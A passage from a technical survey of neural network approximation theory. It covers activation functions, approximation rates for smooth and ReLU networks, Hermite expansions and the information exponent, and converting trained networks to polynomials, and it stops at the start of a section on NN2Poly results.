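Early versions were unstable because multiplying two large numbers gives a larger one, and this growth compounds over many layers. Wang and colleagues therefore made each layer add only a small correction to its input, x + s·f(x), where s is a trainable number between 0 and 1 that starts smaller in deeper layers. They also gave each block of layers the outputs of the previous two blocks. These changes let them train networks of nearly 200 layers. In their smallest convolutional model, accuracy fell by 12.8 percentage points when they instead used a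 standard trainable scale that started at 1.

Putting GELU back into that model lowered its accuracy by between 0.1 and 1 point, depending on where it was placed. Wang and colleagues suggest that GELU's nearly flat left side blocks gradients that the product would otherwise pass on. Replacing the products with sums lowered accuracy by 22.3 points. The model still reached about 58%, presumably because the normalisation is nonlinear too.

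These results are good evidence that image classifiers can do without activation functions, but weaker evidence that polynomials are better, because PolyNeXt also differs from the models it is compared with in depth, layout and training settings. In the version with attention, for example, replacing the polynomial with softmax lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, while replacing the whole redesigned attention module with a standard one lowered it by 1.3. The deep, narrow design also runs more slowly than ConvFormer's at a similar size.

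Wang and colleagues leave language models to future work. They built the fully polynomial version to avoid division and square roots on encrypted numbers, but they have not yet run it on encrypted images.

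## How many units do smooth and ReLU networks need, and can they beat polynomials?

For a target function with d inputs and s bounded derivatives, one hidden layer of N smooth units can reach an error of about N^(−s/d), the same rate as a polynomial with N coefficients. No method whose parameters vary continuously with the target can improve on this rate for every such target. But networks can do much better than polynomials on particular targets. For example, two ReLU units can represent |x| exactly, while the best polynomial of degree n has a maximum error of about 0.28/n on the interval from −1 to 1.

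### From the degree of a polynomial to the number of units

Hrushikesh Mhaskar derived the approximation rate for smooth units in 1996. If the target function and its derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in absolute value, polynomials of degree k can approximate it on a ball or cube with error at most a constant times k^(−s).

Hutter sketches the remaining step, which is to count the units. A polynomial of degree k in d variables is a sum of about k^(d−1) ridge functions, each of which is a one-variable polynomial in some weighted sum a·x. Each ridge function takes k + 1 smooth units, the same number as the power x^k. The total is therefore about N = k^d units, so k is about N^(1/d), and the error k^(−s) becomes N^(−s/d).

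Halving the error multiplies the number of units by 2^(d/s). With ten inputs and two derivatives, that is a factor of 32. With the 784 inputs of a small greyscale image and two derivatives, it is about 10^118. More derivatives reduce the factor, which is only 2 with ten inputs and ten derivatives.

This construction uses the same directions, input weights and biases for every target. Only the output weights change, and they depend linearly on the target. The drawback is that the input weights are very small and the output weights very large. In *Sharp Sobolev Approximation on General Domains by Linearized Shallow Networks*, Li, Mao and Xu (2026) work out how small the input weights must be for Mhaskar's proof to go through. With one input and 2m + 1 units, the spacing h between input weights must shrink at least as fast as 1/√((2m + 2)!). For 21 units this factor is about 3 × 10^(−11). Extracting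 a twentieth power from sigmoids with input weights this small requires output weights above 10^200. This spacing is sufficient for the proof, but other choices of weights can reach the same rate.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Sobolev Approximation by Deterministic and Random Shallow Sigmoidal Networks*, found that much smaller weights suffice for two or more inputs and average squared error. One hidden layer of M sigmoid or tanh units reaches the rate M^(−s/d) with input weights of about N/log N, where N is roughly M^(1/d), and output weights below a fixed power of N. The directions and biases can also be chosen at random, without knowing the target, but then M/log M replaces M in the rate. In experiments with 2, 3 and 10 inputs, they fitted only the output weights by least squares, and the errors fell at close to the predicted rates.

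### A lower bound for continuously chosen parameters

In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved that no method whose N parameters depend continuously on the target can beat the rate N^(−s/d) for every target. The result applies to polynomials, networks of any depth and any other approximation described by N numbers.

1-Lipschitz functions, which are never steeper than slope 1, show why. To build a target f_t, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N + 1 equal cells and put a tent on each, with sides of slope 1 and −1 and a height of 1/(2(N + 1)). We then multiply the tents by numbers t_1, …, t_(N+1) between −1 and 1, at least one of which is exactly 1 or −1, and add them up.

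The allowed lists t form the surface of a cube in N + 1 dimensions. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from this surface to lists of N numbers sends some pair of opposite points, t and −t, to the same list. So the method gives f_t and −f_t the same parameters, and therefore the same approximation. But the two targets differ by 1/(N + 1) at the top of some tent, so the approximation is off by at least 1/(2(N + 1)) for one of them.

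This is almost the best possible. Recording the target's value at the midpoint of each of N equal cells, and using it throughout that cell, gives an error of at most 1/(2N). For smoother targets and more inputs, the same argument uses smooth bumps about N^(−1/d) wide. Bounding s derivatives limits each bump's height to about the s-th power of its width, which is N^(−s/d).

*The Representation Power of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Mhaskar's construction matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, because it changes only N output weights from target to target. Polynomials also match this bound, so for the hardest targets of a given smoothness, smooth networks can beat polynomials by at most a constant factor.

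Hutter defends the continuity condition with an argument about training. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so if two nearly identical functions need very different weights, it may have to pass through many bad approximations to get from one to the other. This is a good reason to distrust methods that violate the condition, but it doesn't prove that trained networks satisfy it. The weights that training finds also depend on the random starting point, and a slight change in the data can lead to quite different weights.

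### How discontinuous parameters beat the bound

Deep ReLU networks can beat the bound by packing many facts about the target function into the binary digits of one weight. For 1-Lipschitz functions of one variable, *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (2020) stresses that any rate better than 1/n with n parameters requires the parameters to depend discontinuously on the target. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) constructs a network with parameters chosen this way, whose error is of order 1/n² with a number of parameters proportional to n.

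The network follows the target, after subtracting a simple piecewise-linear fit, on a grid of n² points. From each point to the next it goes either up or down by a fixed amount, which we can write as ε = 1 or ε = −1. A single number stores n of these moves:

Y = ε_0/2 + ε_1/4 + ε_2/8 + …

The sign of Y is the first move. Doubling Y and subtracting the first move leaves a number that encodes the remaining moves, so repeating this n times reads all n moves. The network stores n such numbers, which together encode n² moves, and uses the same layers to read whichever number applies to the current input.

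The discontinuity arises because a small change in the target can reverse the first move, which changes Y by 1. The construction also needs a ramp with a slope of 2^(n²), or about 10^30 for n = 10, to imitate the sign function with ReLU units. It has about 15n layers, each 11 units wide, which gives about 2,000n weights and biases if the layers are fully connected. The network stores more moves than it has parameters only when n is above about 2,000, where the slope is already 2^4,000,000. It is hard to see how anyone could train or even store such a network.

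The contrived activation function described earlier, which contains a copy of every polynomial with rational coefficients, lets one unit replace k + 1 units in Mhaskar's construction. With one hidden layer and at least two inputs, this improves the rate to N^(−s/(d−1)). Hutter cites a proof by Vitaly Maiorov that no activation function can achieve a better rate with one hidden layer.

A network with two hidden layers of the contrived unit can approximate every continuous function of d inputs on a cube as closely as desired, using (4d + 3)(2d + 1) units in the first layer and 4d + 3 in the second. For two inputs, the first layer has 55 units and the second has 11. The proof starts from Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, which builds every continuous function of d variables out of addition and continuous functions of one variable. The contrived unit can approximate each of those one-variable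 functions. According to *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026), such an activation function can be analytic and sigmoidal, but nobody has a simple formula for it.

Activation functions with simple formulas can have the same property. Yarotsky proved in *Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021) that networks of a fixed size with sine and arcsine units can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. He also showed that most activation functions in practical use cannot do this, according to *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026). The same paper cites another elementary activation function for which 11 layers of width 36d(2d + 1) are enough for d inputs, or 360 units per layer for two inputs.

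*NeuronSeek* (2025) traces these results to dense orbits. If N fixed numbers a_1, …, a_N satisfy no linear equation with rational coefficients, then as w grows, the list sin(wa_1), …, sin(wa_N) eventually comes as close as we like to every list of N values between −1 and 1. The single weight w can therefore encode all N values, but it may need to be very large. For example, only about one w in a trillion brings ten of these sines within 0.1 of zero at once. Reducing the error therefore requires more digits in the weights, even though the number of weights stays fixed.

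### Targets that need fewer units

In 1993 Andrew Barron found a class of targets for which the exponent in the number of units needed does not depend on the number of inputs. The Fourier transform writes a function as a mixture of waves cos(ω·x + b). Barron's condition is that the strengths of these waves, each multiplied by its frequency |ω|, add up to a finite number C.

Each wave is a ridge function, so units can build it, and the whole target becomes a weighted average of units with total weight proportional to C. If we draw N units at random from this average, their mean differs from the target by about C/√N in the mean-square sense, because the error of a sample mean shrinks as 1/√N. The rate is N^(−1/2) for any number of inputs. Hutter adds that one can choose the units one at a time instead of at random, keeping the earlier ones fixed.

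The number of inputs can still affect the bound through C. Smoothness alone guarantees a finite C only for targets with more than about d/2 + 1 derivatives, but Mhaskar's rate is already N^(−1/2) for targets with d/2 derivatives. Barron's theorem is therefore most useful when something other than smoothness keeps C small.

Counting derivatives can also make an easy function look hard to approximate. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* compares √x with a typical path of Brownian motion, the jagged curve that a randomly jostled particle traces over time. The two are about equally rough by the usual measure, and the classical upper bound is about ε^(−2) units for both. But one hidden layer of ReLU units can exactly represent a piecewise-linear function with 16 pieces that stays within 0.001 of √x on the interval from 0 to 1, if the pieces are concentrated near 0, where √x is steepest.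 A Brownian path is rough throughout, so concentrating the pieces in one area does not help in the same way.

### Fixed depth: smooth units adapt, ReLU units hit a ceiling

Liu and colleagues proved that networks of a fixed depth with smooth activation functions reach the rate N^(−s/d) for every s, where N now counts all weights and biases. The depth, counting the output layer, is 6 for average squared error and 7 for uniform error. Their result covers sigmoid, tanh, GELU and SiLU, under the weight limits described earlier.

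Liu and colleagues locate the input in two steps, because giving each cell of the input cube its own switch would make the layers too wide. With one input and 100 cells, ten switches identify which tenth of the interval contains the input. The network subtracts the left end of that tenth, and ten more switches, shared by all the tenths, identify the position inside it. The 100 cell coefficients are stored in the ten-by-ten table of weights between the two groups of switches. In general, a layer of width M can handle about M² cells, which matches the number of weights between two such layers.

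This efficiency also helps with learning from data. Given n noisy samples, the network in this class that fits them best has an expected squared error of at most a constant times n^(−2s/(2s+d)) log n. Apart from the logarithm, no method can do better for every target with s derivatives. The theorem assumes that training finds the best fit.

ReLU networks of fixed depth cannot adapt in this way. The earlier argument that counts straight pieces limits their average error too, because on a piece of length l, every straight line differs from x² by a squared error that integrates to at least l⁵/180. For one input, H hidden layers of width M and the target x²/2 on the interval from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error is at least

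0.037·(M + 1)^(−2H).

This holds however large the weights are. Liu and colleagues combine it with an earlier bound for targets with s derivatives and find that the error on the hardest target falls no faster than (M log M)^(−2·min(H, s)). Once s exceeds H, extra smoothness doesn't improve the rate.

With two or more hidden layers, the number of weights grows like M², so the best possible rate for ReLU networks on very smooth targets is about N^(−H). Liu and colleagues also apply this conversion to one hidden layer, but there the number of weights grows only like M, and the best possible rate is N^(−2), the same as for two layers. For a target with ten derivatives, two hidden layers of ReLU units can do no better than about N^(−2), while Liu and colleagues' smooth networks reach N^(−10).

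The ceiling is on the approximation rate, and it may not matter for a network of a given size. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, the lower bound on the error in approximating x²/2 is only about 4 × 10^(−10). The proof also covers only one input. According to results listed by Liu and colleagues, a single hidden layer of ReLU units with d inputs reaches the best rate for targets with up to (d + 3)/2 derivatives. For 784 inputs, that is more than 393 derivatives. The advantage of smooth units should therefore appear mainly for very smooth targets with few inputs, such as the solutions of many physical equations.

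ReLU networks can also avoid the ceiling by adding layers. If the depth grows like log(1/ε), their error falls like N^(−s/d) up to logarithmic factors, because each added layer makes the multiplication gates that combine local polynomials more accurate.

Liu and colleagues tested the difference on a target with five inputs, a random sum of 50 cosines. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 6,000 units on between 1,024 and 5,792 noisy samples, and tuned the learning rate and regularisation separately for each activation function. As the number of samples grew, the error fell faster for tanh and GELU than for ReLU. This supports the theory only weakly, because the target is about as smooth as possible, the sample sizes span less than a factor of six, and the networks have one hidden layer, while the theorem for smooth units requires five or six. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that differences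 in how well the training worked may also have contributed to the result.

### The polynomial barrier for networks with bounded weights

Mhaskar's theorem puts no limit on the weights. Attali shows that limiting them can keep a smooth network close to polynomials. Consider a one-hidden-layer network g with one input and an analytic activation σ, such as the sigmoid. Suppose its input weights are at most L in absolute value and the absolute values of its output weights sum to at most B.

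Every unit is then analytic inside the same Bernstein ellipse around the interval from −1 to 1, with some parameter ρ > 1. If |σ| is at most M at all the points that the units can reach from this ellipse, |g| is at most B·M on it, and the earlier bound for analytic functions gives

E_n(g) ≤ C·B·M·ρ^(−n).

Now let f be any continuous target and p the polynomial of degree at most n that is closest to g. By the triangle inequality,

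max|f − g| ≥ max|f − p| − max|p − g| ≥ E_n(f) − C·B·M·ρ^(−n).

So g cannot approximate f much better than a polynomial does, because g is itself almost a polynomial.

Attali sets n equal to the number of units, m. For |x|, where E_m is about 0.28/m, it follows that large networks of this kind cannot do noticeably better than 0.28/m. The proof, however, works for every degree n and never uses the number of units. With fixed limits on the weights, we can pick whichever n gives the strongest bound, and the result is a minimum error that no number of units can remove. For the sigmoid and the target |x|, a standard value for the constant C gives these minimum errors:

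| Largest input weight | Total of the output weights | Error for abs(x) is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.00017 |

The biases can take any values here. Making the output weights a thousand times larger barely helps, while making the input weights ten times larger lowers the minimum more than tenfold. (Attali also claims that the barrier is sharp, so that the best network's error is almost equal to E_m(f) for large m. With fixed limits this is false, because E_m(|x|) tends to zero and the network's error does not.)

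The barrier weakens if the limits on the weights grow with the network. The sigmoid's nearest poles are at distance π from the real line, so those of a unit with input weight L are at distance π/L. As L grows, the ellipse must become thinner, and the correction term becomes roughly B·e^(−cm/L) for some constant c. The barrier holds as long as log B grows more slowly than m/L. Either the output weights must grow exponentially in m/L or the input weights must grow about as fast as m to escape it.

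The same estimate explains the weights in the two constructions from 2026. Li, Mao and Xu also give a version for tanh units whose input weights stay fixed as the network grows. If polynomials approximate the target only slowly, the output weights in this version must grow exponentially with N, the degree of a comparable polynomial. Fu and Wang's input weights grow like N/log N, so N/L is about log N, and output weights that grow like a power of N are enough.

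Attali explains that Barron's networks can also avoid the barrier. Barron's condition limits the sum of |c_j|·|w_j|, where c_j is a unit's output weight and w_j is its input weight, so a unit can have a very large input weight if its output weight is small.

A weaker version of the barrier also holds for some smooth activation functions that are not analytic. Attali proves it for functions whose n-th derivative grows no faster than a power of n!, which include some smoothed versions of ReLU. The correction term then contains a root of m/L instead of m/L itself.

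### Matching the activation function to the target

GELU and SiLU have a simple way past the barrier for |x|. Two SiLU units give

[SiLU(kx) + SiLU(−kx)]/k = x·tanh(kx/2),

which is within 0.56/k of |x| for every x. With GELU the error is at most 0.34/k. The input weights have to be large, but the output weights are only 1/k, so rounding is not a problem. The same scaling turns a single SiLU unit into an approximate ReLU unit, since SiLU(kx)/k is within 0.28/k of ReLU(x). A SiLU network can therefore imitate any ReLU network of the same size if its weights may grow.

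The table compares a very smooth target with one that has a corner, on the interval from −1 to 1. Both networks have one hidden layer and no limit on their weights.

| Target | Allowed error | Polynomial degree | ReLU units | SiLU units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^x | 0.001 | 4 | about 17 | 5 |
| e^x | 0.000001 | 7 | about 520 | 8 |
| abs(x) | 0.001 | about 280 | 2 | 2 |
| abs(x) | 0.000001 | about 280,000 | 2 | 2 |

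For smooth targets with few inputs, networks with smooth activations need fewer units than ReLU networks, and sigmoid units would do as well as SiLU for e^x. ReLU is the natural choice for targets with corners. SiLU and GELU networks can handle both kinds of target, using the activation's curvature at a single point for smooth targets and its overall shape for corners.

Limits on the weights change this comparison. The five or eight SiLU units for e^x rely on cancellation, as in the construction of x², so more units are needed if the output weights cannot be large. For |x|, an error of 0.001 requires SiLU input weights of about 560. If no input weight may exceed 10, the barrier for analytic units applies again, and adding SiLU units cannot reduce the error to zero.

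This is less of a problem for ReLU, because ReLU(kx) = k·ReLU(x) for positive k. Its corner is equally sharp at every scale, so a network can represent |x| with no weight larger than 1. Limiting the overall size of the weights still reduces accuracy on general targets. Li and Yang (2026), in *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations*, limit the path norm K, which is the sum, over every route through the network, of the absolute value of the product of the weights along it. They measure error in the target's slopes as well as its values. For one hidden layer, five inputs and targets with two derivatives, their upper bound on the error is a multiple of W^(−1/5) or K^(−1/2), whichever is larger, where W is the width. Lowering this bound tenfold requires 100,000 times as many units, but a path norm only 100 times as large.

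## Do an activation function's expansion coefficients affect what a network learns?

An activation function's expansion coefficients affect what at least some simple networks learn. The universality theorem requires only that the activation function not be a polynomial, so it covers both tanh and GELU. But the Taylor series of tanh at 0 has no x² term, and that of GELU has no x³ term. In a 2026 experiment, small networks learned differently when the activation function lacked the term that mattered for the task. It is much less clear how far this applies to networks with biases, many layers and ordinary data.

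### Learning to combine a sequence

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn to combine k elements of a finite group. A group is a set of operations that one can perform in sequence and undo, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube. A simple example is addition on a clock with p hours. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. Each hour is represented by a list of p numbers, which is a shifted copy of one fixed pattern. The network receives the lists for k hours and must output the list for the sum of those hours.

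The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer, no biases and a polynomial activation function of degree k. Let u_j be what the j-th element contributes to a unit's total. The unit computes σ(u_1 + … + u_k), and if the leading term of σ is z^k, expanding it gives

k!·u_1u_2…u_k

plus terms that leave out at least one element. Those other terms are useless here. If one number in a clock sum is equally likely to take any value, so is the sum, whatever the other numbers are. A term with a missing element is therefore uncorrelated with the answer. When the weights start very close to zero, only the full product affects the direction in which they grow.

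The network then learns in steps. The target list is a sum of waves of different frequencies around the clock, and the units learn these frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest. The error stays nearly flat until a group of units learns the next frequency, then drops sharply. The proof assumes that units stay tuned to a frequency once they have learned it, which was approximately true in simulations.

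The network must also cancel the unwanted terms. It can do this with the signed sum that sigmoid units use to multiply k numbers, which is exact for a polynomial of degree k. With σ(z) = z^k and a 22-hour clock, the construction takes 66 units for k = 2 and 2,464 for k = 6. Deeper networks can avoid this exponential growth in the number of units by combining two elements at a time, but Marchetti and colleagues prove only that such solutions exist, not that training finds them.

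### Tanh, GELU and ReLU on the same task

Marchetti and colleagues also trained networks with standard activation functions on the clock task:

| Activation function | Taylor series at 0 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | x − x³/3 + … | several frequencies at once | like the polynomial |
| GELU | 0.5x + 0.399x² − 0.066x⁴ + … | like the polynomial | several frequencies at once |
| ReLU | none | like the polynomial | like the polynomial |

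Tanh and GELU fit the theory. Each behaved like the polynomial when its series contained a term of degree k and differently when it didn't.

Marchetti and colleagues leave open what the networks do when the term is missing, but the networks may use the next term in the series. For k = 2, the product u_1u_2 of two waves with the same frequency contains a wave of that frequency in the sum of the two elements, which the target requires. Tanh's expansion has no such product, and its lowest terms that involve both elements are of degree 3, such as u_1²u_2. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, so u_1 and u_2 must contain different frequencies to produce the required wave. This would link several frequencies, which may be why the networks learned them at the same time.

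ReLU is harder to explain because it has no Taylor series at 0. For k = 2, its even part, |x|/2, can substitute for x², but this doesn't help for k = 3. Like GELU, ReLU is a straight line plus an even function, so its Hermite coefficient of degree 3 is zero. Judging by its coefficients, ReLU should have behaved like GELU for k = 3, but it behaved like the polynomial. The tiny starting weights may be part of the reason, because they make GELU's x⁴ term negligible next to its x² term, whereas ReLU has the same shape at every scale.

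So the missing-term explanation is plausible for smooth activation functions but incomplete. It also depends on the network having no biases. A bias of 1, for example, would give tanh an x² term.

### How a random layer changes the similarity between inputs

In a wide layer with normally distributed random weights, each unit's weighted sum of inputs is also normally distributed, so the Hermite expansion is more useful here than the Taylor series.

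Take two inputs of length 1, and let ρ be their inner product, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For a unit with standard normal weights and no bias, the two inputs give totals X and Y that are standard normal and have correlation ρ. Write σ as a_0h_0 + a_1h_1 + a_2h_2 + …, where h_i is the i-th Hermite polynomial, rescaled so that its average square is 1. The average of h_i(X)h_j(Y) is ρ^i if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out the two expansions therefore gives

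average of σ(X)σ(Y) = a_0² + a_1²ρ + a_2²ρ² + …

This average measures how similar the layer's outputs are for the two inputs. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, used the series to analyse many network designs. For ReLU, multiplied by √2 so that its average squared output is 1, the terms up to degree 2 are

1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π) ≈ 0.318 + 0.5ρ + 0.159ρ².

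At ρ = 0.5 this gives 0.608, and the exact value is 0.609. The degree-3 term is zero and the degree-4 coefficient is only 0.013. (Apart from the constant, the coefficients are in the same proportions as the variance shares of the earlier Hermite fit.)

Two inputs at right angles therefore have a similarity of 0.32 after one random ReLU layer. Applying the exact formula repeatedly gives 0.49 after two layers and 0.87 after ten, so different inputs become more similar as they pass through a deep random network. Daniely and colleagues note that, with enough depth, the similarity function becomes degenerate for every nonlinear activation function.

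The coefficients affect learning most directly when training changes only the output weights, or when the network is so wide that its hidden weights barely change. The network then combines nearly fixed random features. The coefficients determine how strongly each polynomial degree is represented in those features, and training cannot add a degree that is missing.

In *Beyond ReLU*, Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) worked out which degrees are missing in this setting for inputs on a sphere. Bias-free ReLU and GELU networks with one hidden layer have no odd components of degree 3 or higher, because each unit is a linear function plus an even function. Bias-free tanh networks can only represent odd functions, however deep they are. Adding biases removes both limits, and for ReLU and GELU, adding a second hidden layer without biases also works.

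If no degree is missing, the exact coefficients matter less than how fast they shrink. ReLU and leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs where ReLU is flat, have different coefficients. But with biases, very wide networks of either kind can represent the same class of functions, and adding layers doesn't change that class. A kink in the activation function makes the strength of high degrees fall like a power of the degree. With smooth, non-polynomial activation functions, it falls faster than any power, which can slow down learning. Holzmüller and Schölpple caution that this setting doesn't capture everything about neural networks. In particular, it leaves out what happens when the hidden weights move far enough to pick out a useful direction in the data.

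### The information exponent

The simplest targets for studying that movement have the form f(θ·x), where x consists of d independent standard normal numbers and θ is an unknown vector of length 1. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, trained a single unit f(w·x), with w also of length 1, to find θ. They assumed f is known and used each sample for only one gradient step.

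Let m = w·θ, and let u_j be the coefficients of f in the rescaled Hermite polynomials. The correlation series then gives the average squared error, apart from noise in the labels:

2u_1²(1 − m) + 2u_2²(1 − m²) + 2u_3²(1 − m³) + …

In d dimensions, a random w is almost at right angles to θ, and their overlap m is around 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. If u_1 is not zero, the error still has a clear slope at such a w. If the first nonzero coefficient is u_3, the slope is proportional to m², which is 0.0001 here, and noise easily hides it.

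The information exponent k is the lowest positive degree whose coefficient in f is not zero. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that it sets the number of samples needed, up to logarithmic factors:

| Function f | Information exponent | Samples needed | With d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sigmoid, x³ | 1 | d | 1,000 |
| x², abs(x) | 2 | d log d | 1,000 |
| x³ − 3x | 3 | d² | 1,000,000 |
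| x²e^(−x²) | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |

The last example comes from *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026). Subtracting 3x from x³ makes the task about d times harder because it removes the function's linear Hermite component.

When k is 2 or more, training uses nearly all its samples to find a direction noticeably better than random. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues allowed 90 million samples to learn x³ − 3x from a random start. When the unit started from m = 0.5, it converged quickly, within a budget of 1.5 million. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends the lower bound of about d^(k−1) samples to ordinary gradient descent, which doesn't hold w at length 1.

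So far the unit's activation function has been f itself. If it is a different function g with coefficients v_j, the part of the error that depends on m becomes

−2(u_1v_1m + u_2v_2m² + u_3v_3m³ + …).

Only degrees present in both the target's and the activation's expansions affect what the unit learns. If the target is x² − 1 and the unit is linear, the average error is the same for every w, so training moves w at random. The same happens when the target is x³ − 3x and the unit is a ReLU without a bias, because ReLU's coefficients are zero at every odd degree above 1. *An initial alignment between neural network and target* (2022) derives these coefficients in closed form.

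The signs of the coefficients also matter. If u_2v_2 is positive and u_4v_4 is equally large but negative, with no other shared degrees, the error is lowest at m = 1/√2, so the unit stops improving at a correlation of about 0.71 with the right direction. In this model, the activation's coefficients determine both whether training succeeds and how long it takes.

### Transforming labels and reusing data

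The d^(k−1) sample requirement depends on the training method. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) shows that training on a smoothed version of the loss takes only about d^(k/2) samples for k ≥ 3. For x³ − 3x and d = 1,000, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a million.

Further improvement requires using the labels differently. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues point out in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) that in the average gradient of the squared error, the label y appears only multiplied by a function of x. Training can therefore use only correlations with y itself. Transforming the labels first creates other correlations. For example, if y = z³ − 3z, where z = θ·x, then y is uncorrelated with z, but the average of y³z is 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324. Cubing the labels therefore lowers the information exponent from 3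 to 1.

Damian and colleagues call the lowest exponent such a transformation can achieve the generative exponent. For polynomials it is 2 if f is even and 1 otherwise, according to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), so no polynomial is very hard in this sense. But Damian and colleagues construct smooth functions with any generative exponent k*, and show that two broad classes of efficient algorithms need about d^(k*/2) samples when k* exceeds 2. An exhaustive search would need only about d samples but an impractical amount of computation.

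Gradient descent can transform the labels without anyone programming it to, if it uses the same data twice. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with one unit that starts at w = 0. After one step on a sample (x, y), w is a multiple of yx, so the unit's total for that same x is a multiple of y, say cy. The next gradient then contains

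yσ′(cy) = σ′(0)y + cσ″(0)y² + c²σ‴(0)y³/2 + …

The activation's Taylor coefficients therefore determine which powers of the label are available. For the target z³ − 3z, the y³ term provides the missing correlation.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two gradient steps on the same batch, with a number of samples proportional to d, are enough for a broad class of targets. Their theorem requires every derivative of σ to be nonzero at 0. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU fail this condition, but a sigmoid with its input shifted by 1 meets it. The condition is probably stricter than necessary, because reusing a batch also worked in their simulations with ReLU, which isn't differentiable at 0. With d = 5,000 and 15,000 samples, two steps on one batch found a direction correlated with θ for the target z³ − 3z,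 while training on fresh samples did not.

Targets that are even functions remain harder because they take the same value at z and −z, so no transformation of the label can be correlated with z. Dandi and colleagues show that no fixed number of steps with order d samples is enough to learn them. Lee and colleagues allow longer training and prove that about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for every polynomial f, including even ones.

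Even the generative exponent does not fully determine how hard a problem is. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that heavy noise can make learning hard for efficient algorithms even when the generative exponent is favourable. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that the information exponent is no longer a useful guide to gradient descent when a learner gathers data interactively, because the samples are not independent.

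### From these proofs to ordinary training

The proofs simplify training considerably. Ben Arous and colleagues train one unit, and Dandi and colleagues keep the output weights fixed. Lee and colleagues train the hidden layer before the output layer and give each unit its own activation function, a sum of Hermite polynomials up to a degree that depends on the target. In all three papers, the main results for networks assume normally distributed inputs and a target that depends on only one or a few directions.

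Experiments show that some of the effects occur without all these assumptions. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary network of 1,024 ReLU units on z³ − 3z. With 16,384 steps on a single batch, it reached a low test error with a number of samples roughly proportional to d. When each sample was used only once, the network failed to find the direction even with on the order of d² samples. Like the tests of group composition, this experiment used synthetic data. It is good evidence that reusing data matters, but little evidence about whether GELU's missing x³ term affects a language model, where biases or extra layers can make up for it.

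Lower-degree terms in the target can also help deep networks learn. Gradient descent cannot efficiently learn an unknown parity, which is a product of inputs, when it is the only term in the target. Ren and colleagues prove that a deep network can learn the parity if the target also contains the smaller products from which it is built. The network learns products of two inputs in one layer, multiplies them into products of four in the next, and so on. The number of samples and the running time grow only polynomially with the number of inputs. The proof applies to training the layers one at a time by coordinate descent, but in practice people usually train all layers together.

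## Can a trained network be replaced by a polynomial?

For some small trained networks, a low-degree polynomial gives nearly the same outputs on typical inputs. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a compact set, so a suitable polynomial always exists if the activation functions are continuous, but it is hard to find one with a manageable number of coefficients. The two main methods are to expand each activation function around a point and to fit one polynomial to the whole network over an assumed distribution of inputs.

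### Expanding layer by layer

Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, convert a trained network one layer at a time. Each unit in the first hidden layer receives a weighted sum u of the inputs. Replacing tanh(u) with its Taylor polynomial at 0, such as u − u³/3, and multiplying out gives a polynomial in the original inputs. For u = (x + y)/2, this is

x/2 + y/2 − (x³ + 3x²y + 3xy² + y³)/24.

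A unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of such polynomials, which is also a polynomial. The method substitutes this sum into the Taylor polynomial of that unit's activation, and repeats the step for each layer up to the output. The weights alone determine the coefficients, so the conversion needs no data.

The polynomial's degree multiplies at every layer. Cubic expansions in four hidden layers give degree 3⁴ = 81, and a general polynomial of that degree has 95,284 coefficients even with only three inputs. Computing each coefficient also requires adding up contributions from the different ways of splitting its term into factors. The term x_1²x_2x_3 can be split in 11 ways, for example into x_1² and x_2x_3 or into x_1x_2 and x_1x_3. Morala and colleagues save time by listing the splits once for each pattern of exponents, since x_1²x_2x_3 and x_3²x_2x_5 split in the same way. They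 also discard all terms above degree 2 or 3 at every layer.

### Keeping the sums near zero

The Taylor series of tanh(u) converges when |u| < π/2. To keep each sum u in this range, Morala and colleagues scale the inputs to between −1 and 1 and, during training, force the absolute values of each hidden unit's weights and bias to add up to 1. This keeps |u| at or below 1 in the first layer. Since tanh maps the interval from −1 to 1 into itself, the same holds in every later hidden layer.

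This constraint slows training. In one test it also made the sums in the deeper layers shrink towards 0, where tanh is almost a straight line. The polynomial is then accurate partly because the network has become less nonlinear.

The constraint doesn't guarantee accuracy once the method discards high-degree terms. For example, three tanh units in a row, each with weight 1 and no bias, satisfy it. Their cubic polynomial is x − x³, because each unit subtracts x³/3. At x = 1 this gives 0, while the network's output is 0.57. The linear polynomial, x, gives 1, which is closer.

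### How well NN2Poly worked

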